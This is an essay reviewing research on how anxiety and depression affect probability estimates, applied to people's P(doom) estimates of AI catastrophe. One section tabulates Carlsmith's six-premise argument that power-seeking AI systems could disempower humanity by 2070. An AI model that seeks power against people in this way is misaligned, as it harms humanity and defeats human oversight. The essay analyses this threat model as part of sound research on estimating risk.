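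The lack of a difference on world events matters most for AI, because famines are the closest thing on the list to a global catastrophe. But it is weak evidence. With groups of 43 and 35, researchers would miss a standardised difference of 0.4 more often than not. A famine somewhere in the developing world is also close to certain, so ratings may have had little room to differ. After cognitive therapy, the patients' ratings fell for all five kinds of event, including world events. Their ratings of world events could therefore have been slightly raised before treatment. But White and colleagues had no untreated patients to compare them with, so the fall could also have happened only because people give lower ratings the second time they fill in a questionnaire.

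Research on social anxiety has found a similarly narrow effect. A meta-analysis by Fung, Yip and Alden (2019), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, found that people with more symptoms of social anxiety judged negative social events more likely, but not other negative events. Other psychological problems could not explain this. The effect may be even narrower. In *Specificity of cost and probability biases in social anxiety*, researchers asked 757 people about situations in which others excluded them or put them down, and the answers supported the idea that socially anxious people are especially sensitive to threats to their status.

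People who have just been through a trauma are an exception. White and colleagues describe earlier research on patients with acute stress disorder, which doctors diagnose in the first month after a trauma. These patients gave raised estimates for outside dangers, social embarrassments and bodily symptoms. They suggest that raised estimates may start out broad, while a person is still in shock, and narrow over time to reminders of the trauma, but they call this a guess that needs testing. If they are right, a person who has recently become alarmed about AI might give high estimates for all sorts of bad events for a while.

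### Spiders, snakes and aeroplanes

Fearful people do not always overrate everything about the thing they fear, as Hengen and Alpers found with spiders and snakes. Fear of spiders correlated only 0.04 with the judged chance of coming across one, but 0.84 with the judged chance of panicking at the sight of one. For snakes, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.70.

These last two correlations are very large, but they probably aren't very informative. A person who panics around spiders is right to expect to panic around them, so asking about that is close to asking about the phobia a second time. The judged chance of bodily harm, such as a bite, is a better test. Hengen and Alpers combined six questions about harm, four of which were about snakes. The combined score correlated at 0.50 with fear of snakes and 0.29 with fear of spiders.

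People who feared spiders also gave higher estimates of bad outcomes from snakes and everyday troubles, though the increase was greatest for spiders. Chronic worriers thought they were more likely to run into everyday troubles in the first place. That judged likelihood had a correlation of 0.26 with worry and 0.29 with trait anxiety. Worry was unrelated, however, to the judged chance of meeting a spider or a snake.

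A P(doom) combines similar judgments, including how likely people are to build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and how likely things are to go badly if they do. If fear of AI works like fear of snakes, frightened and calm people should roughly agree about when such AI will arrive but disagree about what happens next. If it works like chronic worry about everyday troubles, frightened people should also expect powerful AI sooner. A single overall figure can't distinguish these possibilities, so a study of temperament and AI would need to ask for the two judgments separately.

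Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016), in *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, found a broader effect than they expected. They asked 60 people who were very afraid of flying and 55 who were hardly afraid of it to imagine themselves in various situations and estimate the percentage chance that something bad would follow. One question was about a collision with another plane five minutes after take-off. Others were unrelated to flying, such as one about lightning setting the person's house on fire.

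| Kind of event | Average estimate, afraid of flying | Average estimate, not afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Bad events while flying | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| Other bad events | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Good events | 9.9% | 6.7% |

The standardised differences are about 1.6 for bad events while flying and 0.7 for other bad events. Mavromoustakos and colleagues had predicted no difference for the other bad events, because an earlier study of people with claustrophobia had found none. The difference for good events was not statistically significant.

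The 0.7 difference may have little to do with fear of flying itself. Mavromoustakos and colleagues did not measure depression or general anxiety, and they point out that either could have produced it. Women also made up 52 of the 60 fearful fliers but only 25 of the 55 others. The study compared people from the two extremes and omitted everyone in between, which makes a difference look larger than it would in an ordinary sample. Even the calm fliers gave very high estimates, averaging 13% for disasters of this kind, so many people were probably using the numerical scale loosely to mean something like "unlikely".

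### Is there a general pessimism?

People's ratings of different misfortunes have more in common than they would if each fear affected only its own subject. Booth and colleagues found a general factor in their Istanbul students' ratings of 86 bad events. It was modest, but about three times as large as the next factor. For the 12 bad events on the final questionnaire, a single factor explained about 42% of the variance in a new group of students' ratings.

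That figure partly reflects the choice of events, since Booth and colleagues looked for ones that fitted a single factor. The general factor may be real pessimism, but it could also come from how people use the answer scale, since some people say "might happen" about nearly everything.

In *A Behavioural Test of Depression-Related Probability Bias*, Booth's group measured how quickly people responded to sentences about the future instead of asking them for ratings. As predicted, people with more depressive symptoms responded relatively quickly to sentences saying that bad events might occur, and slowly when the events were good. But the probability stated in the sentence made no difference. If these participants had really thought bad events more probable, it should have mattered whether a sentence described the event as likely or unlikely. The researchers said their two studies failed to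 demonstrate the bias convincingly. Perhaps people with more depressive symptoms just find negative sentences easier to process.

The best-known evidence for a general effect comes from a mood experiment in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate the frequency of many risks. The sad report raised estimates for risks of all kinds. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of natural hazards, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the greatest increase for risks that resembled the story. An account of a happy event lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

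Johnson and Tversky's result helps the temperament argument because the participants were estimating how common risks are in general, not what would happen to them. It also shows causation, which questionnaire studies cannot. But the experiment changed people's mood for only a few minutes, while a temperament lasts for years. The result is good evidence that someone who has just read a frightening article about AI may give a higher P(doom) than they would on another day. It does not show whether the same effect permanently raises the estimates of people who are anxious year after year.

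### When the misfortune belongs to someone else

Butler and Mathews found that trait anxiety made little difference to Oxford students' estimates for other people. Booth and Sharma repeated the comparison with 185 of their Kent students, who rated 40 events for themselves and then for Sam, "a typical student in your class".

Trait anxiety correlated at 0.44 with students' estimates of how likely bad events were to happen to them, but at 0.01 with their estimates for Sam (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.15). The correlations were the same for depressive symptoms, and were 0.35 and 0.01 for state anxiety. Students' ratings of the different events were as consistent with one another for Sam as for themselves, so they were not answering at random about Sam. More anxious students did not give gloomier answers for Sam, which also counts against the idea that anxious people just choose gloomier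 answers on every questionnaire.

Even at a correlation of 0.15, the highest value in that interval, anxiety would be a poor guide to someone's estimates of other people's risks. If you picked two people at random, the more anxious one would give the higher estimate about 55% of the time.

Fear of flying seems to follow the same pattern. Mavromoustakos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who feared flying and people who didn't gave equivalent answers to questions that weren't about themselves, such as how many people die in airline accidents. In their own study, they asked people to imagine themselves on the plane, and the two groups' answers were nearly 30 percentage points apart.

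There is also some evidence that fear can go with higher estimates of a danger shared by a whole country. Hengen and Alpers mention research after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found that more fearful people gave higher estimates of risks related to terrorism. But this fear followed a particular attack, and like the mood in Johnson and Tversky's experiment, it may have little to do with how anxious people usually are.

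### From spiders to extinction

The results on Sam suggest that people with high trait anxiety mostly believe that they themselves are in danger, rather than that the world is dangerous. The forecasting reader's proposal that neuroticism is "a global prior on danger" requires them to believe that the world is dangerous. A student can think she is unusually likely to fail, lose her friends and fall ill without expecting anything unusual to happen to humanity.

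Human extinction is an awkward case because it would happen to Sam and to the person answering at the same time. If AI kills everyone within ten years, it kills you, so you should think your own death from AI in that time at least as likely as extinction, and you can consistently think it more likely. An anxious person might think it quite likely that they will die in some AI-related disaster and still give an ordinary estimate for extinction. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions. If trait anxiety went with higher answers only to the question about their own death, a high P(doom) would be little reason to suspect an anxious temperament.

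The research on Sam has limits too. Many of the 20 bad events involved failing exams or annoying friends, and only some involved things like cancer, violent crime and natural disasters. Booth and Sharma combined them into one score, so a small effect on the more serious events could have gone unnoticed. Students also know a good deal about what usually happens to other students, but nobody has experience of what usually happens to a species that builds machines more capable than itself. That lack of facts might give a person's general outlook more influence over their estimate of AI risk than over their guesses about a classmate.

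So we shouldn't assume that the correlation of about 0.3 is the same size for AI extinction. In the closest measurements, trait anxiety has a correlation near zero with the judged probability of events that would happen mainly to other people, and the broader effects come mostly from passing moods or recent shocks. But if fear of AI resembles the narrow fears of patients and people with phobias, people who are afraid of AI will give higher estimates of an AI catastrophe than people who aren't. That would be just as true of calm people who became afraid of AI after reading about it.

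## How does anxiety raise a probability estimate, and what lowers it again?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people may estimate the probability of one from examples they remember, reasons they can think of, how they feel, or a story about how one event would lead to another. Psychologists have suggested how anxiety might distort each of these, and have tested most of the suggested mechanisms on everyday misfortunes. Some of the mechanisms could plausibly raise a person's P(doom), but others depend on experiences that nobody has had with AI.

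### Remembering examples

The availability heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Mavromoustakos and colleagues suggest that it explains why people who fear flying give such high estimates for air disasters. Those people may easily recall flights on which they thought they were in danger, or news reports of crashes. With a related shortcut, the simulation heuristic, an event seems more likely the easier it is to imagine.

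Calm people take these shortcuts too. *Memory and Probability* presents a model in which people estimate probabilities by retrieving experiences from memory, and supports it with experiments. In this model, people overestimate the probability of an unlikely event when something prompts them to think of it, and neglect the event when nothing does. Asking someone for their P(doom) is a prompt, and so is an hour on a forum about AI risk. A relaxed person who works on AI safety gets such prompts every day, while a nervous person with no interest in AI may rarely get one.

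Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so people can only recall substitutes, such as films or older technologies that went wrong. For temperament to matter, anxious people would have to recall or picture these substitutes more easily than calm people who had seen the same films.

### Having reasons to hand

In *Worry Is Reasonable* (1991), MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian found that chronic worriers had more reasons at hand why a bad event would happen to them, and fewer why it would not. This explanation suits AI better than one based on memory, because people can have reasons to expect something that has never happened. Someone who can think of eight reasons why an AI project would go wrong and only one why it would go right will probably expect it to go wrong, even if that one reason is very good.

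But worriers could have more reasons without those reasons causing their higher estimates. Booth and Sharma (2021) tested this with 278 undergraduates in *Biased probability estimates in trait anxiety and trait depression are unrelated to biased availability*. The students came up with reasons why various good and bad events might or might not happen to them, then rated how likely the events were. If reasons explained the effect of anxiety, anxious and calm students who found reasons equally easily should have given similar ratings. But trait anxiety was still clearly related to pessimistic estimates after Booth and Sharma held the availability of reasons constant, and so was depression.

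They accept that another way of measuring availability might change the result. A student might, for example, think of only one reason but find it overwhelming. They also accept that someone should repeat the study with patients. Chronic worriers may differ from students who are merely high in trait anxiety. Even so, the study directly tested a popular explanation and did not support it.

Worry and trait anxiety seem to have different effects on how people deal with problems. Davey, Hampton and colleagues (1992), in *Some Characteristics of Worrying*, gave questionnaires to 105 London students, whose worry and trait anxiety scores correlated at 0.57. With trait anxiety held constant, students who worried more said they looked for more information when something stressful happened (a correlation of 0.23). With worry held constant, the more anxious students reported less logical analysis (−0.23)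 and less confidence in their ability to solve problems.

Worriers may therefore have more reasons to expect trouble partly because they have looked for information. That could make their estimates better or worse, depending on what they read. The same students also reported more avoidance, and all of these findings rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. But if a worried person has spent a year reading about AI safety, a critic can't dismiss what they learned just because worry led them to start.

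### Using a feeling as evidence

Someone who feels tense while boarding a boat may conclude that the boat is unsafe. Gasper and Clore studied this kind of inference in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998). If people treat their anxiety as evidence of danger, they should give it less weight once they attribute it to something irrelevant, such as too much coffee.

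In Gasper and Clore's first experiment, people with low trait anxiety lowered their estimates of risk when they were led to attribute their current anxiety to an irrelevant source, but people with high trait anxiety did not. A second experiment suggested that people discount a feeling this way only when it is out of character for them. Anxious people are used to feeling anxious, and they seem to assume that the feeling is informative.

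A third experiment changed what people thought they should base their judgments on. When they thought they should rely on facts rather than feelings, attributing the feeling to another source reduced its effect on their estimates, whatever their trait anxiety. So anxious people can set a feeling aside, but apparently only if they believe both that its cause is irrelevant and that they shouldn't base the judgment on feelings.

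This is probably the best explanation for someone making the temperament argument to use. It applies to lasting anxiety as well as passing moods, doesn't require memories of similar events, and should matter most when facts are scarce. It may also explain why Stravinsky's music made Stöber's students more anxious but no more pessimistic, since they could easily tell that the music was making them tense.

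However, if people trust the feelings that are typical of them, a habitually calm person may treat calm as evidence of safety. Someone who has never felt alarmed about AI could be relying on a feeling just as much as someone who worries about it. The kind of unpleasant feeling also matters, because frightened people tend to be pessimistic about future events and angry people optimistic. Being mainly angry with AI companies might therefore not raise a person's risk estimate.

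### Following a worry to its end

Cognitive therapists sometimes help patients follow a worry to its worst outcome, so they can see how unlikely or bearable that outcome is. Vasey and Borkovec (1992) turned this into an experiment in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*. Participants named a possible bad consequence of something they worried about, then said what would be bad about that consequence, and so on. A student worried about an exam might go from failing it to leaving university, having no career, and eventually dying alone.

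Chronic worriers produced longer chains of consequences than other people and, unlike them, became more uncomfortable as they went on. With few exceptions, the two groups mentioned the same kinds of consequences, but the worriers rated them as more likely. Vasey and Borkovec think worriers have asked themselves "what if?" so often that they have many answers ready.

The worriers had longer chains and still found the events in them more believable. This is odd because each added step also has to happen, so a longer chain should usually end in a less likely outcome.

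In later research, worriers also carried on for longer when the chain was about something good, which complicates the explanation. They may just be slow to feel finished. They also tend to bring their own inadequacies into the chain, whatever the topic. Arguments that AI will cause human extinction don't usually depend on the speaker being inadequate, so they aren't typical of a chronic worrier's chain.

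### How small increases add up

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. One person gets those chances right, while another puts each of them at 90%. Their overall estimates are

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

At each step, one of them thinks the next event is fairly likely and the other thinks it is very likely. The difference at any single step may seem small, but it compounds, and their estimates for the outcome are 8% and 59%.

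Even much smaller differences matter. If the second person raises each chance by only a tenth, from 60% to 66%, the result is about 12.5%, or about 1.6 times the correct answer. Lowering each chance by a tenth, to 54%, gives a result of less than 5%. In general, multiplying the chance of each of *n* steps by a factor *k* multiplies the result by *k*ⁿ.

Random mistakes partly cancel out over several steps, because some are too high and others too low. An anxious temperament might push every step the same way, which would distort the final estimate more. Vasey and Borkovec's worriers rated the events in their chains as more likely than non-worriers did, but those chains were about their own worries, so it is a further assumption that anxious people would do the same at each step of an argument about AI.

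### A chain with numbers

Some arguments about AI risk also proceed one step at a time towards the worst outcome. The best known is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The argument has six premises, and the table gives Carlsmith's probability for each. The last two columns come from multiplying those figures.

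| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that the chain reaches this step and stops | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 13% | 52% |
| Making systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making attractive ones that do | 40% | 31% | 21% |
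| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%, and in 2022 raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Like a person who catastrophizes, Carlsmith imagined a series of events leading to disaster, but he estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 40% chance that AI systems would take power from nearly all of humanity if they had already done enormous damage, but only about a 5% chance that the whole series would happen. A frightened person can easily forget the "if" and treat the 40% as though the earlier steps had already happened.

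Carlsmith's figures also imply a 31% chance that the chain stops because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to make than unsafe ones, and an 8% chance that people stop the systems after serious damage. When someone describes a disaster, it helps to ask how it could fail to happen at each stage. If they have no answer, or treat the question as naive, they may be catastrophizing.

Finally, other people can check each premise. Several reviewers published their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%. Readers can see which premises produced the disagreement and examine the arguments for them.

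Someone could meet all these standards and still overestimate the risk. If an anxious forecaster added five percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five premises, the overall estimate would rise from about 5% to 8%. A complacent forecaster who subtracted five points from each would get about 3%. Writing the steps down makes either bias easier to find but doesn't remove it.

Dividing an argument into steps can also make the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. When people judge each step, they often forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and they hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so the product shrinks with every step they add. They may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith's figure, for example, covers only AI systems that seek power, and not people who use AI to build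 weapons. An estimate therefore has to include the other ways the catastrophe could happen as well as the ways it could be avoided.

### When a threat seems to be approaching

Another suggestion is that anxious people have a looming cognitive style, a lasting tendency to picture dangers as growing and approaching quickly. People with a phobia of spiders, for instance, exaggerate how fast a spider is moving towards them. In the main questionnaire for this style, people consider ambiguous situations that might lead to rejection, injury or death, and report how quickly the danger seems to be growing.

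*Looming Cognitive Style and Its Associations with Anxiety and Depression* (Yeo, Hong and Riskind, 2020) combined 141 results from 61 articles. The links between looming and symptoms were moderate, and generally stronger for anxiety than for depression. That difference is unusual, since anxious and depressed people share many other habits of thought. Riskind is also the main proponent of the theory.

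It is less clear that looming raises probability estimates. Yeo and colleagues cite research in which looming predicted anxiety even when the researchers controlled for people's tendency to overestimate how likely threats are. Two people could give a danger the same 10% chance, and the one who pictured it rushing towards them might be much more frightened.

If looming affects estimates of AI risk, it should mainly make people expect the danger sooner, so those who see it approaching quickly should differ most from others about the next few years. But in the forecasting study that one reader tried to explain by personality, the worried and sceptical groups disagreed mainly about 2100. Someone who says that AI is improving quickly may also be right, since speed is partly a matter of fact.

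### Lowering an estimate in 25 minutes

Gangemi, Gragnani and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing probability overestimation of threatening events*, tested whether three techniques from cognitive therapy lower people's estimates. They recruited 319 volunteers in Rome who were not patients and split them at the median into high and low trait anxiety groups. Each volunteer read one of three stories. In one, you are waiting at a restaurant for your partner, who is coming by motorbike and is late. You have heard on the radio about a serious accident involving motorbikes on the ring road, and your partner's phone is off. Readers of this story estimated the percentage chance that their partner's motorbike was in the accident.

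The researchers then assigned them at random to a technique or a control task:

- **Pie technique:** they listed other things that might have happened, gave each a probability, and drew them as slices of a pie chart.
- **Inverted pyramid:** they estimated how many people were in the most general version of the situation, then in narrower and narrower versions, ending with the few to whom the bad event happens.
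- **Cumulative probability:** they gave a probability to each event in the sequence needed for the disaster, then worked out the probability of the whole sequence.
- **Control task:** they underlined words with double consonants in an Italian text.

The last technique is the chain calculation, as therapists use it. For the motorbike story, a volunteer might estimate the chance that the partner took the ring road, was there at the time of the accident, and was one of the riders who crashed. Everyone then gave a new estimate, and another four weeks later. The table shows the averages.

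| Trait anxiety and task | First estimate | After the task | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, pie | 43% | 22% | 31% |
| High, inverted pyramid | 47% | 17% | 27% |
| High, cumulative probability | 42% | 26% | 37% |
| High, control | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| Low, pie | 33% | 19% | 22% |
| Low, inverted pyramid | 39% | 11% | 25% |
| Low, cumulative probability | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| Low, control | 35% | 34% | 35% |

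The first estimates averaged about 45% among people with high trait anxiety and 36% among the rest, a standardised difference of roughly 0.35. Since everyone answered in percentages, this is further evidence that the effect does not depend on verbal scales. However, Gangemi and colleagues excluded volunteers whose first estimate was below 5%, so the difference among all volunteers may have been larger or smaller.

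All three techniques lowered estimates substantially in both groups. The anxious volunteers' estimates were about a fifth higher than the others' before using a technique, and they were still about a fifth higher after both groups had cut their estimates by roughly half. The techniques seem to have corrected a mistake both groups were making, perhaps concentrating on the accident and forgetting the many ordinary reasons why someone might be late.

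Multiplying the steps lowered estimates less than the inverted pyramid did. Among the anxious volunteers, most of the reduction from multiplying had disappeared four weeks later, though that group had only 38 people. Gangemi and colleagues point out that working through a sequence of events keeps attention on the catastrophe, while the other two techniques direct it elsewhere. Someone who calculates a P(doom) in stages might therefore also want to consider what else could happen with AI.

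Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, the experiment is good evidence that changing how people think can change their estimates. It does not show that anxiety caused the high estimates, since nobody can assign trait anxiety at random. It also does not show whether the lower estimates made anyone less anxious, because the volunteers did not report their anxiety again after using the techniques.

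The purpose of the techniques was also fairly obvious, whereas underlining consonants gives people no hint that they should change their minds. The volunteers' ratings of how serious the accident was did not fall, which suggests that they weren't simply giving milder answers to everything. A fairer comparison would include people who listed every way a partner might come to harm, and their estimates might well have gone up.

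### What therapy changes

Cognitive behavioural therapy lasts longer and involves people with anxiety disorders. Patients learn to examine frightening thoughts and gradually face what they have been avoiding. Draheim and Anderson (2021), in *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders improve threat reappraisal?*, combined 19 randomised trials with 1,594 participants. Treated patients came to see threats as less serious than patients in the comparison groups did, with a standardised difference of 0.76.

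The difference was 1.08 when the other patients were on a waiting list, but 0.37 when they had a different kind of therapy and 0.29 when they had some other active control. A good part of the larger figure may therefore come from things that treatments have in common, such as attention from a therapist and the expectation of getting better.

The effect was largest for panic disorder (1.06), smaller for social anxiety (0.60) and smallest for generalised anxiety disorder (0.35). The difference may depend on how easily patients can test their fears, though this is only a guess. Panic patients often fear that a racing heart means a heart attack, and they can find out within minutes that it doesn't. People with generalised anxiety disorder worry about many things, some of them years away, and can't easily test those fears. Worry about AI is more like generalised anxiety than panic in this respect.

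These trials show that therapy changes how people appraise threats, but not that calming someone down lowers their probability estimates, because the therapist also works on the estimates directly. Booth, Mackintosh and Hasşerbetçi note that cognitive behavioural therapy targets both repetitive negative thinking and probability bias. A patient may give a lower estimate because they feel better, because they worry less, or because they have spent three months with a therapist who questions their estimates. Threat appraisal can also include how bad an event would be, so some of the improvement may not concern probability.

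### Does the estimate come first?

A high estimate may also cause anxiety. Therapists who try to change patients' estimates usually hope to make them less anxious, which assumes that expecting bad events contributes to their anxiety.

A review called *Threat Reappraisal as a Mediator of Symptom Change* examines the evidence for this assumption in 25 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety. In 13 of them, changes in threat appraisal statistically accounted for at least part of the improvement in anxiety. But a third factor could produce that pattern by changing both appraisal and anxiety. Six studies found that changes in appraisal caused anxiety to fall, which is encouraging for the theory, but only seven tested this.

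Tough, Grafton and colleagues (2024), in *The Contributions of Attentional Bias and Expectancy Bias to Fluctuations in State Anxiety*, studied people who were becoming anxious. They told 141 American adults that they would soon watch a film about refugees, which might be distressing or uplifting, though there was no film. The participants first read 64 pairs of comments, one upsetting and one harmless, supposedly from earlier viewers. The researchers briefly flashed symbols beside the comments to find out which one people were attending to.

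People who attended more to the upsetting comments became more anxious, and changes in what they expected from the film fully accounted for this link. That fits the idea that people notice bad news, expect something worse, and then feel anxious. However, Tough and colleagues did not control which comments people attended to, so this order is partly an assumption. They also asked people how saddened or appalled they expected to feel, not how probable they thought an event was.

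Over longer periods, there is evidence that expectations and feelings influence each other. Booth and colleagues cite research in which pessimistic expectations predicted later depressive symptoms, and other research in which changes in probability bias helped explain improvements in anxiety during treatment. Gasper and Clore's experiments show that feelings can also influence risk estimates. A person could easily get caught in a loop in which a high estimate makes them anxious and the anxiety makes the estimate seem right.

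Researchers could test whether anxiety raises people's P(doom) or a high P(doom) makes them anxious by treating anxious people's insomnia without discussing AI. If anxiety was keeping their P(doom) high, it should fall as they slept better and felt calmer. If they were anxious because they found the arguments convincing, it should stay about the same.

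## Are the anxious wrong, or are the calm?

Suppose a misfortune happens to 20% of people in a given year. When researchers ask people for their own chances, calm people say 10% on average and anxious people say 25%. The anxious people's average is five percentage points too high, and the calm people's is ten points too low. Researchers who compared the two groups would still report a probability bias among the anxious, because their estimates are two and a half times as high.

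In most research on probability bias, researchers never check what happened to the people who gave the estimates. They would need to follow those people over time and count how often the events occurred to tell whether the anxious or the calm were wrong.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens with frequency *q* and someone always gives it probability *p*, their average score will be

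$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is the same for everyone. The first is the penalty for missing the true frequency, which here is 0.01 for the calm people and 0.0025 for the anxious ones. The calm estimate is 10% and the anxious estimate is 25%, so the anxious are closer when the true frequency is above 17.5% and the calm are closer when it is below.

The answer depends partly on which events researchers ask about. For very rare disasters, a higher estimate is nearly always less accurate. Mavromoustakos and colleagues asked about events such as a collision with another plane just after take-off, which happens on far fewer than one flight in a million. Both calm and fearful fliers probably greatly overestimated the chance of air disasters, and the fearful fliers were further off. For common events such as headaches and quarrels, the higher estimate could easily be the right one.

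### Worries that did not come true

Some of the most quoted evidence that anxious people are wrong comes from patients who wrote down their worries and later checked them. LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, followed 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder. For ten days, phone messages prompted them to record their worries and how likely they thought each was to come true. They tracked the outcomes until day 30, and independent raters coded the records. The study found that 91.4% of the predictions did not come true. The most common result for an individual was that none came true.

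However, a worry that doesn't come true isn't necessarily a mistake. If the patients had given each worry a 9% chance, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated when 91% didn't come true. We can learn little about their accuracy from the failure rate without the probabilities they recorded.

Those probabilities do seem to have been too high. LaFreniere and Newman report that the average expected likelihoods were "much greater" than the observed ones, and MDedge's *Tweaking CBT to boost outcomes in GAD* describes such patients' predictions early in treatment as "unrealistically sky high". The patients were thinking about unlikely dangers and also overestimating how likely they were.

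Sloat's *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True* reports that clients gave two probabilities for each worry, one emotional and one logical. LaFreniere told Sloat that for some clients the gut feeling was 85% and the rational estimate was zero. If about 9% of such a client's worries came true, the gut feeling would be 76 percentage points too high and the rational estimate 9 points too low. So when someone gives a P(doom), it matters a good deal whether it is their gut feeling or their rational estimate.

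It is also unclear how calm people would have done. The diaries were part of a randomised trial with 51 participants, but the 22 in the other group also had the disorder, and they recorded everyday thoughts instead of worries.

A high proportion of calm people's worries might well have failed to come true too, because a worry diary records only the dangers people worry about. Someone whose estimates are right on average can still, by chance, overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. She will tend to worry most about the ones she overestimates. Her diary will then make her look pessimistic, because it leaves out the dangers she underestimated and so never worried about.

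Precautions also make it hard to tell whether a worry was justified. A patient who fears missing a deadline may work all weekend and meet it. LaFreniere told Sloat that critics had feared patients would conclude that worrying had kept them safe, but that the patients did not come to believe this. Even so, a few of the worries may have failed to come true because the patient acted on them. Any attempt to score warnings about AI would face the same difficulty, since a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards.

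One experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers set the true probabilities themselves. It compared 166 people who had generalised anxiety disorder with 105 who did not. Participants repeatedly chose between symbols, some of which were more likely than others to make a happy face appear or an angry face go away. Those with the disorder were slower to learn which symbols were better, and their later estimates of how often a choice led to a good outcome were less accurate, particularly when good outcomes were very likely. This is fairly direct evidence that people with an anxiety disorder can be worse at judging frequencies, though the frequencies they misjudged were those of good outcomes.

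### Predictions for the coming month

A fairer test gives everyone the same list of events, asks for probabilities and then checks what happened. *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis, 2006) reports such a test of 153 people whose depressive symptoms ranged from slight to severe. Participants estimated the probability of 40 events over the next 30 days, then reported which ones had occurred. Those with more symptoms had a more pessimistic bias, measured against what happened to them. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007) describes a replication at Ohio State University that found the same relationship.

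*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later, larger version that Strunk worked on with Joe Maffly-Kipp and others. They recruited 372 adults with either very many or very few depressive symptoms. Each participant gave a percentage chance for 20 good events, such as taking a leisure trip, and 20 bad ones, such as getting a headache. Participants repeated the survey one and two months later, each time also reporting which of the events had happened.

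The depressed participants expected fewer good events than they got, and the others expected more. A researcher who had only compared the groups with each other could have wrongly blamed the whole difference on one group.

The result was different for the bad events, which are more relevant to AI. People with more depressive symptoms predicted these less accurately, but Dolan reports that this held whether their guesses leaned towards optimism or pessimism. Someone can be inaccurate because their estimates are consistently too high, or because they are scattered, some too high and some too low. You can correct consistently high estimates by lowering them, but you can only trust scattered ones less, and any particular estimate may be too low.

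When a good event happened, the depressed participants readily raised their estimate of its chances for the next month, but they often lowered it again the month after. When they changed their estimate for a bad event, though, they tended to keep the new one. This could gradually make someone gloomier even if the news was mixed.

Part of the difference between the groups was accurate, because the depressed participants also had fewer good experiences. A lonely person who thinks a party invitation is unlikely may be right, and an anxious person may have good reasons to expect more trouble than a calm person does. The two can give different estimates of their own chances of a headache and both be right. But human extinction would happen to everyone, so differences in how their lives are going can't justify different estimates of it. If their estimates differ, either they have different information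 or at least one of them is misjudging the information they have.

These three sets of predictions are evidence about depression rather than anxiety. They were also checked against people's own reports of what happened, and a depressed person might forget a pleasant evening or not count it as pleasant.

### Are calm people too optimistic?

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average they thought they were less likely to suffer misfortunes and more likely to enjoy good things. Since a whole class can't have below-average risk, Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism. Many psychologists have since found the same pattern, and it has become the usual reason for thinking that calm people are the ones who are wrong.

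Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that much of this optimism could be a statistical artefact. Suppose that a disease will strike 5% of students and that each student knows whether they will get it. The 95% who won't get it correctly say that their risk is below average, and the other 5% correctly say that theirs is above. In percentage points, these differences cancel out, because out of every 100 students, 95 are 5 points below the average and 5 are 95 points above it.

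But the questionnaires usually offered a short scale, for example from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"). If the healthy students choose −1 and the others choose +3, which is as high as they can go, the average is

$$0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 3 = -0.8.$$

The class appears to be optimistic although every student has answered correctly.

Small samples make this worse. In a class of 25, there is about a 28% chance that nobody will get the disease, in which case all 25 students could correctly put themselves below the average for students in general. People also tend to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are. Someone who accurately judges their own risk but exaggerates everyone else's will again seem optimistic.

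Harris and Hahn showed that this kind of question can't be used to determine whether people are realistic or too optimistic, because most people really do have a below-average risk of most rare misfortunes. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a percentage and comparing it with what happened. Maffly-Kipp's least depressed participants were still too optimistic by that test, but they overestimated how often good things would happen to them. This doesn't show that calm people underestimate disasters.

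### Good news and bad news

Other researchers have studied how people respond to new information. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or burglary. After each estimate, the researchers told them the average risk for people like them, and later asked them to estimate their own risk again. An average of 30% was good news to someone who had said 40% and bad news to someone who had said 20%. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

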